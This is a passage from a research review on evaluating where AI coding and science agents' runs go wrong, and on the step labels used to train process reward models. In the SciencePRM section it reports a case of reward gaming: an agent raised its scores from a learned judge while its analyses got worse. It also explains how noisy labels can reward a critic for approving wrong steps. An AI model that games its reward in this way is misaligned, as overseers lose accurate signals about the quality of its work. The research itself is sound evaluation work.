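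The accuracy of their diagnosis system, also called TrajAudit, varied with the position of the error:

- When the error fell in the first fifth of a run, the system named the right step in 19 to 26% of cases, depending on which language model it used.
- When the error fell around the middle, between 35% and 65% of the way through, it named the right step in 54 to 57%.

When the system was wrong, it named a step after the first mistake 81% of the time. An agent may settle on a bad plan before it changes any code, and the system then tends to choose the first edit based on that plan. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty with early errors in multi-agent runs.

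Run length had no such clear effect. TrajAudit identified the right step in 46.7% of runs with 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% of runs with 71 or more. These percentages are consistent with groups of 30 and 20 runs, so the difference could be due to chance, but accuracy did not drop sharply in the longest runs.

If mistakes often fall in the same place, a judge can score well without reading the run. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) collects runs by agents working on scientific tasks such as drug discovery and genomics. Always naming the first step as the mistake would be right in 68.1% of the 116 runs with errors. Bansal and Balaji estimate that random guessing would score about 7%. This seems too low, because their runs average 4.1 steps, and guessing in a run of that length would score about 24%. By either estimate, a judge with 60% accuracy would do much better than random guessing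 but worse than always naming the first step.

Errors cluster on the first step partly because of how the data were collected. Software detected the errors from failed tool calls and words such as "mistake", and the first step is usually a tool call. Human labels would probably be more spread out.

Guessing by position could still inflate scores in Traverse. Rahman and colleagues argue that no fixed guess would succeed because first mistakes are widely spread, but they don't report how well the best fixed guess would do. The median positions give a minimum. In science, half of the 38 first mistakes fall within the first three steps, so always guessing the most common of those steps would be right in at least 7 of the 38 runs (18%). The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 6% for terminal runs and 4% for software. The true figures could be much higher, so Opus's 7.2% on software may be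 no better than a fixed guess.

### Giving the judge a better view of the run

Most of a coding agent's log is tool output, such as file listings and source code. TrajAudit hides this output unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error". On average, it hides the output of 95% of steps, and the model can reopen any of them. Before the model starts, a separate call reads the failed test and suggests which phase of the work probably went wrong.

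With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit identified the decisive step in 52.0% of the runs. The same model reached 24.5% when it read the whole log at once, and 30.4% with each of the two best existing methods. TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 34.3% without the suggestion from the failed test, and to 38.2% without hiding the output. Wang and colleagues also tested TrajAudit with four other models, which scored from 40.2% to 55.9%, so even the weakest did better than Sonnet did with any of the older methods.

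*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead reorganises the log of a run into a tree. Steps that only read or search stay under the current state, while steps that change something open a new branch. The model reads short summaries of the steps, then inspects suspicious steps in full.

CodeTraceBench, one of the collections that Traverse draws on, requires the judge to list all the relevant wrong steps. Three general models had F1 scores of 16 to 19 on it when they read the raw logs and 46 to 48 when they used CodeTracer. CodeTracer's tree accounted for about 18 points of the gain. The models also processed about half as much text with CodeTracer.

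Scores were lower on harder tasks, which also had longer runs. Scores with CodeTracer fell from 51–53 on easy tasks to 39–40 on hard ones. Li and colleagues report that CodeTracer's lead over a simpler version grew with run length, from 1.2 points on short runs to 5.1 on long ones. These figures are weak evidence about length because they don't fit the paper's main results, in which CodeTracer leads that version by about 27 points overall.

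### How Scout learned to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether a small model could learn this task from examples. They trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, from a thinking version of Qwen3-4B:

1. Gemini 3 Flash received software and terminal runs with the correct label for every step, and wrote an explanation of each label. The team had it try again until its verdicts matched all the labels.
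2. Scout learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 runs.
3. Scout then wrote its own analyses of the runs, four at a time, and reinforcement learning favoured those that agreed best with the labels.

For flawed runs, the reward in the last stage was:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps flagged) + 0.3 × V

Here V is 1 if Scout's overall verdict on the run is right and 0 otherwise. For runs without a labelled mistake, the part in brackets is 1 if Scout accepts every step and 0 if it flags any.

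As with localization F1, a judge that approves everything scores 0 on a flawed run, but a plain average of the two shares would give it 0.5.

The reward formula gives no special weight to the first mistake. In a run with 20 correct steps and 5 wrong ones, if Scout misses the first wrong step but labels all the others correctly, its reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86. Flawed terminal runs have 7.5 wrong steps on average, so missing the first one usually lowers the reward only slightly. Wrong steps also tend to come in a row. In terminal runs, 58% of the steps after a wrong step were wrong too, compared with 5% of those after a correct one.

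Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 software and terminal runs outside its training data, and on the science runs. They write that it located failures better than much larger models and could still locate them in the science runs. Their paper has no table of these scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. They also don't say whether Scout beat the larger models on science.

### Choosing among runs

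Rahman and colleagues give more detail about a second use of Scout, choosing the best of several attempts at a task. Scout estimates the probability that each run is correct, and the run with the highest estimate is chosen. They report that this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Both starting figures are single-run scores for Claude Opus 4.6.

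The candidate runs came from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had used them to test an untrained judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its method averages all the scores the model might give a run, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. It also repeats the comparison and uses three separate criteria. The table combines results from both teams, although the published runs may not be exactly the same ones Scout judged.

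| Method of choosing | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Random run | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, method of Kwok and colleagues | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Perfect choice | 92.1% | 84.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Scout solved three more of the 500 tasks than Gemini 3.0 Flash and one fewer than the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its result on Terminal-Bench is better, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is only about three of that benchmark's 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs were terminal tasks, and Rahman and colleagues don't say whether they included any of the 89.

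Using Scout to choose among 16 runs raised success on the science tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%. Scout's training included no science runs, so some of what it learned seems to carry over, but the gain is small.

### General ability, errors and one rubric

The results suggest that strong general reasoners can't find these mistakes simply by reading a log. The largest models did poorly, and a much smaller one reportedly did better after training on fewer than 2,000 runs. The other experiments cast doubt on Rahman and colleagues' stronger claim that none of the large models has acquired the ability to locate failures. TrajAudit doubled the accuracy of a model without such training, and CodeTracer more than doubled the scores of three, so general models can do much more of this task than their scores on raw logs suggest.

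Scout may also have learned one set of labelling habits as well as how to recognise errors. Its training and test labels follow the same definition, which closely matches the one in CodeTracer's prompt. CodeTraceBench's annotators worked backwards from the failed test, with a reference solution at hand. Rahman and colleagues' definition excludes hindsight, but a wrong step is easier to recognise once you know how the run ended. Scout could learn where such annotators tend to place the first mistake, while the general models had only a short definition. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found that judges from different model families who used that definition named the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, and that the agent's chance of success often did not fall at the step they named.

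Success on the science runs would show that Scout's skill extends to a new subject, but not to a new definition of a mistake, because the same team labelled those runs by the same rules. The selection results don't depend on the team's labels, since the tasks' own tests and answers decide which runs succeed. These results suggest that Scout learned real differences between good and bad runs, especially as the training labels treat many failed runs as free of mistakes. But choosing a run only requires judging each run as a whole. Testing Scout on the coding runs that Wang and colleagues labelled, or on AgentProcessBench, would show whether it can also find the first mistake when other people define what counts as one.

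## Do labelled first mistakes mark where a run was lost?

A labelled first mistake is a reader's judgement, and it doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded without that step. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues tested such labels by restarting a coding agent at many points in its failed runs and counting how often it then solved the task. They measured no fall in the agent's chance of success at about two thirds of the steps that judges had labelled. Weak judges explain only part of this. A step can be a real mistake without lowering the agent's chance of success, and many failed runs have no single step at which the agent lost the task.

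### The chance of success at each step

The prefix value of a step is the probability that the agent will solve the task if it carries on from the end of that step with the steps it has left:

V(t) = P(success, continuing after step t)

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In an invented example, an agent has to fix a bug and starts with a 0.6 chance of success.

| Step | Chance afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
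| 1. Opens an unrelated file | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2. Reads the wrong class and decides that the bug is there | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3. Edits that class and submits the result | 0 | 0.1 |

In a failed run, the drops always add up to the starting chance of success. Step 2 has the largest drop, so Shen and colleagues would call it the decisive step. Who&When's definition is stricter, because correcting the step must turn the failure into a success. A judge might well label step 3 instead of step 2, because a wrong edit is easier to see than the wrong idea behind it.

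The point of no return is the earliest step after which the team can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays at or below 15%. With 24 continuations, meeting that standard requires all 24 to fail. A 10% chance of success would usually produce at least one success in 24, so the point of no return in the example would probably be step 3.

### How the team measured it

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B with thinking off and had 100 steps per task. It attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each and solved 68% of them on average. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. Failed runs on tasks like these are little help in finding where a run was lost, because the agent either had no chance of success from the start or nearly always recovered from its mistakes. The team therefore used only the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times out of eight.

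To restart a run, they re-executed its commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared every output with the original. About a quarter of the runs did not replay exactly, often because a command printed random values, so they dropped those runs. They built curves for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They concentrated the continuations where the chance of success seemed to fall and on either side of the steps judges had labelled.

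Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn that a restored state may look identical to the original but behave differently. In their test, up to 20 of 24 restored states diverged from the live run because the snapshots did not store a random number generator's position. But the final result never changed, and Shen and colleagues need only the right average success rate, not an exact repeat, so the risk to their curves is probably small.

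### Where the labels fell

The four main judges, all OpenAI models, read each failed run once with Traverse's rubric and prompt. They also read ten successful runs without being told the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

| Judge | No mistake reported in failed runs | Successful runs flagged | Labels with no measured drop | Labels on the decisive step |
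|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 measured | 1 of 19 |
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 measured | 2 of 23 |

Across the four main judges, 66% of the labels fell on steps with no measured drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Sixteen continuations on each side of a label can't rule out a small drop. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no drop about a third of the time, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would look that way only about once in twenty. Most of the labels with no measured drop therefore can't mark a large loss.

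Of the 162 labels, 67 were early, coming before the decisive step, and 43 were late, coming after the point of no return. In two runs the point of no return was step 0, which means that the agent had little chance before it started and any label in those runs was bound to come too late.

In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library Matplotlib. It read the right class at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the problem lay in a different class and searched for that one, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three judges labelled the first mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. o3 labelled it at step 49, a test run that passed.

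In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit, and in 81% of decisive steps the agent only read something. Traverse's rubric doesn't count steps where the agent only reads, so some of the mismatch comes from the rubric rather than the judges.

The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, but they are closely related models. Among less closely related judges, the most similar pair was GPT-5.5 and o3, which agreed on 21 of the 57 runs and on 14 of the 47 failed runs. Both often changed their answers when they read the same run again. Over three readings of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer every time on 6 runs and o3 on 5.

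The decisive step is also hard to identify reliably. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for even half of the total loss. In simulated repeats of their procedure, Shen and colleagues found the true decisive step only 28% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore have matched the measured step in only about 53 of the 188 answers.

A more lenient score is the share of total loss that falls within one step of the label. It was 16% for each of the GPT-6 models, 14% for the human and 4% for a randomly chosen step. Reading the run evidently helps the GPT-6 models find where it was lost, but only a little.

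### Restarting failed runs

A developer could use a labelled first mistake to decide when to abandon a run and use the remaining steps to start again. Shen and colleagues estimated how well this would work and compared it with starting again at a measured restart point, which is the first step where a fresh start is at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing.

| Restart at | Success, failed runs only | Success, all runs of these tasks |
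|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| Measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| Decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| Point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Step 10, always | 37% | 37% |

Across all runs, restarting at any judge's label did worse than never restarting. GPT-5.5 and o3 placed the first mistake in failed runs too late, around step 40 on average. Restarting failed runs at the GPT-6 models' labels did slightly better than restarting them at the measured point, but these models also flagged mistakes in most of the successful runs, and restarting a successful run risks losing the success.

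The comparison favours the measured points, because the team assumed that using them would never restart a run that was going to succeed. Restarting every failed run at step 10 worked even better, so the GPT-6 labels may have done well on failed runs mainly because they came early. The results show that these judges can't reliably tell a failing run from a successful one, but they are weaker evidence about whether the labels are in the right place.

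The team also tried 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting is the same as continuing. Restarts in those runs succeeded 26% of the time, and the estimate for continuing was 27%. In the other 17 runs, 49% of restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing, so abandoning a failing run at the right moment can help. The team did not try real restarts from the steps the judges labelled.

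### Mistakes that cost nothing

Defenders of first-mistake labels can reply that a step may be wrong given the evidence and still not make the run fail, because the agent would have recovered. Rahman and colleagues allow for this in Traverse by treating a labelled mistake in a solved run as survivable.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that four reasoning models made about the code and the task during 400 coding runs, and found that harmless mistakes were common. At least 9.6% of the claims were false, and 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one false claim. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led to a defect in the submitted code.

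Two thirds of the incorrect solutions traced back to those few claims. When the team corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89% of cases. Only 11.5% of these corrections solved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour.

An agent's chance of success can also fall when it has made no mistake on the evidence it had, for example if a bug report fits two files equally well and it picks the wrong one. A first-mistake label is meant to record whether the agent reasoned badly, which matters for training, while the prefix value records whether its chance of success fell, which matters for deciding when to restart.

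The GPT-6 models flagged eight of the ten successful runs, which this reply doesn't fully justify. Their prompt defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome, and the human flagged only one of those runs.

Prefix values also depend on the agent, since a weak agent may fail because of a wrong idea that a stronger one would reconsider. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of the tasks, and built curves for 60 of its failed runs. The judges did about as badly. There was no measured drop at 63% of their labels, and 14 of their 240 answers identified the decisive step. But 58% of this agent's continuations ran out of steps, so a falling curve often meant that the agent was running out of steps rather than that it had made a bad decision.

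### When an error becomes unrecoverable

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied the same question by reading logs. They labelled 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks by seven models, each used in three agent systems. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people checked them. The labels mark three points: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

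Half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The first visible sign typically came at about step 16. The median gap between the error and the point where the run could no longer be recovered was one step, though in 239 runs it was more than ten. Shen and colleagues found a median gap of six steps between the decisive step and the point of no return. Both studies suggest that agents usually lose a task early, often through a wrong belief. In the terminal runs, 58% of the decisive errors involved information the agent already had but misread, forgot or failed to check.

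In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed silently, and it built the site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues judged the run unrecoverable from step 6, but the first error message appeared at step 23. Even then, the agent could probably have moved the files. The team acknowledge that "unrecoverable" here means only that they saw no recovery. Restarting the agent several times from step 6 would show how often it recovers.

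An error alone does not distinguish a failed run from a successful one, since 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one. The runs differed more in how agents reacted to error signals. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and in 37% of failed runs before the point of no recovery.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use a stricter test. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the first change to the records after which even the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs contained such a change. In the rest, the agent typically gave up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label then marks the step where it gave up. Always choosing the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels in the data they tested, but it did little better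 than chance on failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step.

### Accepting several answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) argues that many failures have more than one valid explanation. If a team of agents writes code before searching the web, one expert may call that the mistake, while another accepts the plan and blames a later step.

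In 289 multi-agent logs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16% were marked by all three experts and 56% by only one. Some of these differences are probably oversights rather than real disagreements, because the experts did not discuss their labels afterwards.

The benchmark ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them. It also ranks them using a judge model's answers from three readings of the log. The judge's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when its ranking puts the steps marked by the most experts near the top. On the longer logs, from Magentic-One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. On the shorter logs, from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random ranking. The reasoning model o3-mini scored about the same as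 Claude on the long logs but only 0.39 on the short ones.

These results don't fully support In and colleagues' conclusion that earlier low scores came from flawed benchmarks and not from a lack of ability. The new score gives partial credit and accepts more steps, so it would be higher even if the judges were no better. The judges still did much worse on long logs, and the score measures agreement with experts, not whether correcting a step would have saved the run.

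### Weak judges or an unsettled target

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) separates the two explanations better because it uses no labels. It tested 13 models on 62 failed runs by small agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. For each run, the model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. To allow for lucky recoveries, the score subtracts the agent's success rate when it repeats its original action at the same step.

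The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points and GPT-6 Astra by 43, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Current models can therefore often find a useful place to intervene, at least when they know that the run has failed. A run may have several such places. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can work, but only one would match the label in a benchmark that labels a single step.

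The models still have room to improve. With Grok's corrections, 56% of the continuations succeeded. Choosing the best of the 13 models' corrections for each run would have raised this to 72%. Longer reasoning also helped Claude Haiku 5.5, whose score rose from 32 points at high effort to 47 at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol gained less than 5 points between medium and maximum effort, which could be chance.

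Benchmarks differ in how much of a low score reflects weak judges. Traverse's annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake, but the best judges found at most a third of these mistakes in software and terminal runs. Most of that gap is probably because the judges did not apply the rule as the annotators did. In Shen and colleagues' study, the human and Claude Opus 5.5 used the same rule but agreed on only 15 of 30 failed runs, so some of the gap may reflect habits that the written rule does not convey. In multi-agent logs, experts often mark different steps, and their disagreement probably explains more of the gap. A judge that scores 20% on such logs may be able to diagnose far more than 20% of the failures, but only a test that carries out its corrections can show how many.

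## Why critics get weaker training signals where answers cannot be checked

Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs to test existing labels. In mathematics, developers more often use restarts to produce the labels, because a program can compare each new attempt with the known answer. This method needs an answer key, and it works only if a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, which is often untrue outside mathematics. The methods used in its place also make mistakes. Some of these mistakes only slow training, while others teach a critic to approve wrong steps.

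### Labelling steps with rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the method for mathematics:

1. A model writes a solution, and a program divides it into steps.
2. From the end of each step, a second model (the completer) writes eight rollouts, each ending in an answer.
3. A program compares these answers with the known one.
4. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any rollout reached the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of rollouts that did.

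The soft label estimates the chance of success after a step, which is the same quantity as Shen and colleagues' prefix value. It does not measure whether the step is true.

In an invented example, a $40 shirt is reduced by 25% and then by a further 10%, so it costs $27. A solution takes both reductions from the original price and gets $26. Seven of the eight rollouts from that step repeat the mistake, but one starts again and reaches $27. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, 0.125, while the hard label marks the step as good because at least one did. On a difficult problem, a sound step may be marked as bad because a weak completer fails all eight times.

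*Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that its definition adds noise. It still used hard labels, which were simpler to train on, for about 440,000 solutions. The resulting PRM chose answers better than a majority vote did. From 256 solutions per problem by a large Llama 2 model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 39.4% for the vote. But a PRM of this kind had a localization F1 of only 31.5 on ProcessBench.

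*Athena* (2025) points out that hard labels depend on the number of rollouts, the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the completer. It therefore keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree.

### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions make the method much less reliable. If a wrong step leaves the completer with no idea of the answer and it guesses among k options, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right is:

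P(wrong step passes) = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^8

The table also shows a stricter rule, under which a step needs three successes.

| Type of answer | One guess is right | At least 1 of 8 | At least 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% | 4% |
| A number, guessed right once in 1,000 tries | 0.1% | 0.8% | almost 0% |

The stricter rule seems to solve the problem for questions with ten options, but it rejects more sound steps. If the completer succeeds 30% of the time after a sound step on a hard question, the original rule wrongly rejects that step 6% of the time and the stricter rule 55% of the time. More rollouts would distinguish a 30% success rate from a 10% one, but they would take more compute.

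Real completers don't guess evenly among the options. A wrong step may lead every rollout to the same wrong option, and the step is then correctly labeled as wrong. But if the completer can rule out half of ten options, the wrong step will be labeled as correct 83% of the time. Hiding the options helps with a question such as which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, but not with a question such as which of four legal arguments is best.

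Rollouts also take a lot of compute for agents. Labelling a 30-step run with eight rollouts per step takes 240 continuations, each in a restored copy of the environment.

### What wrong labels cost

Suppose a critic gets a reward of 1 if its yes-or-no verdict on a step matches the label, and 0 otherwise. If a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, a right verdict earns 1 − e on average and a wrong verdict earns e. The difference is what the critic can learn from:

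reward gap = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Detecting a gap 0.6 times as large therefore takes about 2.8 times as many examples (1 / 0.6²).

| Share of wrong labels (e) | Reward gap | Examples needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
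| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

These factors apply to a critic that is right a little more than half the time. If a critic is right 90% of the time, wrong labels also make its rewards more variable, and the factor at e = 0.2 is about 6.

More data can overcome random mistakes of this kind, but not systematic ones. If eight rollouts pass 57% of the wrong steps on ten-option questions, then e is 0.57 for those steps and the reward gap is −0.14. A critic that recognised the wrong steps would get more reward by approving them, and more data would only reinforce this behaviour. With four options, the gap is −0.8.

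A PRM that outputs a probability would do better, because it could learn to score these wrong steps at about 0.57 and sound steps near 1. A higher threshold would then separate them.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows the effect of systematic mistakes on training a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems. Rewarding the model for matching the known answers raised its score on a set of MATH problems by 5.5 points, compared with 4.5 for matching the consensus of several other models and 1.5 for matching its own majority answer. Repeated samples from one model contain the same systematic mistakes, which other models are less likely to share. A panel of models could therefore provide labels where there is no answer key, although its members may also share mistakes, especially in fields where none of them performs well.

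### Labels from models, checklists and people

Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models (PRMs) from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and measured their localization F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Labelled examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
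|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. The PRM trained on rollout labels did better on grade-school problems and much worse on Olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. A completer that often fails after sound steps would produce this pattern. Few of these problems have answers that are easy to guess, so rollout labels would probably be even worse on multiple-choice questions.

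A selection test would not have shown the difference. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, those trained on labels from the team's rollouts scored 65.9, compared with 65.3 for the judge's labels and 64.9 for human labels, and none of them beat a majority vote.

The team then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. A PRM trained on this subset, about 40% of the data, did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Two imperfect sources of labels can therefore be used to check each other, but the solutions they agree on are probably easier than the rest.

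A stronger model can label steps in any field, though not always accurately. If Zeng and colleagues' hand check of VersaPRM's labels is representative, about a quarter of the solutions were mislabelled. Random mistakes at that rate would nearly quadruple the number of training examples needed, but a single model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the model has learned a false statement about biochemistry, for example, it will mark that statement as correct every time.

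Inserting errors into solutions gives exact error locations, because the developer knows which step they changed. But a critic trained this way may learn to spot inserted errors rather than natural ones, as with the medical benchmarks. Formal checkers also give exact labels, but only for reasoning written in formal notation.

Checklists are an option where experts can write down what makes a step valid. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tried this with an agent that analyses gene-activity data. Its six rules include checks that the agent normalised its data before applying a test that requires normalised data, and that it corrected for running many tests at once. Training with these rules led to success on 33% of tasks, compared with 21% for a reward that checked only whether each step ran and used real data.

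Ma also trained a small judge, partly on correct analyses with exactly one step corrupted. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised success from 18% to 46%, while a perfect choice would have reached 67%. The judge was less dependable as a training reward. The agent's success peaked at 53% after 20 updates, close to the 56% reached with a reward for correct answers, and then fell to 36%. Ma attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which the agent earns higher scores from the judge but gets worse at the task. The fall was visible only because the tasks had known answers. The judge's scores alone could have kept rising while the analyses got worse.

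In the Qwen team's comparison, models trained on human labels located wrong steps best, despite having the fewest examples. Scout learned from fewer than 2,000 human-labelled runs. But experts label slowly, as they did for Who&When.

### Step labels against whole-solution labels

Critics can be trained without step labels, which avoids the noise in those labels. Differences in labels partly explain why PRMs lost their advantage over ORMs outside mathematics in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Across the 14 subjects, the PRMs learned from VersaPRM's model-made step labels, while the ORMs learned from the answer key, which gave them cleaner and simpler labels. In mathematics, where the PRMs kept their advantage, people had labelled the steps.

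Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise directly by flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. On grade-school problems, the PRM that only outputs scores became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while a PRM that writes out its checks declined less. Because the flips were random, the experiment doesn't show how a labelling model's systematic mistakes would affect either PRM. It also measured verdicts on whole solutions, not how well the PRMs found the wrong steps.

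The PRM that writes out its checks still did badly across the 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues trace this to how they made its training data. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the checks, and the team kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. This filter is more likely to remove long solutions. If the verdicts match each label 95% of the time, it keeps 77% of five-step solutions without errors but only 21% of thirty-step ones. The PRM ended up with 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the matching ORM, whose checks had to match only one label per solution.

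This PRM tended to help least in subjects where the remaining solutions differed most in length from the test solutions (a correlation of −0.63). The team tried better labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a looser filter. Both kept more solutions, but neither removed much of the length mismatch or improved the results, so the mismatch is still an untested explanation.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length. Their measurements only partly support this. Subjects with longer solutions tended to show smaller gains for the PRM that writes out its checks (a correlation of −0.61), but length had almost no relationship with gains for the PRM that only outputs scores (−0.06).

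Lee and colleagues tested whether outcome reward models (ORMs) simply memorise which answers are right. When they replaced the intermediate steps of some mathematics solutions with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' scores fell markedly, so ORMs do use the reasoning. The team recommends ORMs when step labels are noisy, but this advice assumes that an answer key exists. Without one, a model or a person would also have to label the whole solutions.

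### Finding steps without step labels

An ordinary ORM doesn't point to a step, but whole-solution labels can still teach a model to do so. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a PRM that learns in this way:

1. It estimates, for each step, the probability that the solution has gone wrong by that point.
2. A formula combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution, giving more weight to the higher ones.
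3. Training moves the combined probability towards the label, which says only whether the solution contains an error.

The weight of step t is proportional to exp(p_t / α), where p_t is the estimate for that step and α controls how strongly the high estimates dominate. With an α of 0.2, estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.89, compared with a plain average of 0.50. A sound solution gets a low combined probability only if all its estimates are low, so the PRM has to raise its estimate at the kinds of step that appear in flawed solutions but not in sound ones.

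Taking the highest estimate did not work. The PRM learned to keep its estimates near zero until the last step and then score the whole solution there, which made it an ORM in practice.

On VersaPRM's data, this method reached a localization F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a PRM trained on every step label. That is strong evidence that a critic can learn to locate errors without being told where each one is. However, the whole-solution labels came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's step labels, not from checking answers. A solution was marked as flawed if any of its steps was labelled wrong, so one that reached the right answer through a faulty argument counted as flawed, whereas an answer check would have passed it. The result therefore shows that knowing the location adds little once a labeller has read the steps and decided whether there is an error, but not that an answer key is enough.

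In mathematics, where the team did use answer checks, the method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for rollout labels on the same solutions and base model. The PRM trained on human step labels in the Qwen team's comparison scored 56.5, but it learned from different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

Another test suggests that a moderate number of flawed solutions with right answers does little damage. In a balanced set of human-labelled solutions, the team replaced a fifth of the sound ones with flawed ones but still labelled them as sound. This made about 10% of the labels wrong, and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. On Omni-MATH, by comparison, experts found errors in about half of the solutions with right answers.

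### Research proposals, a field without a key

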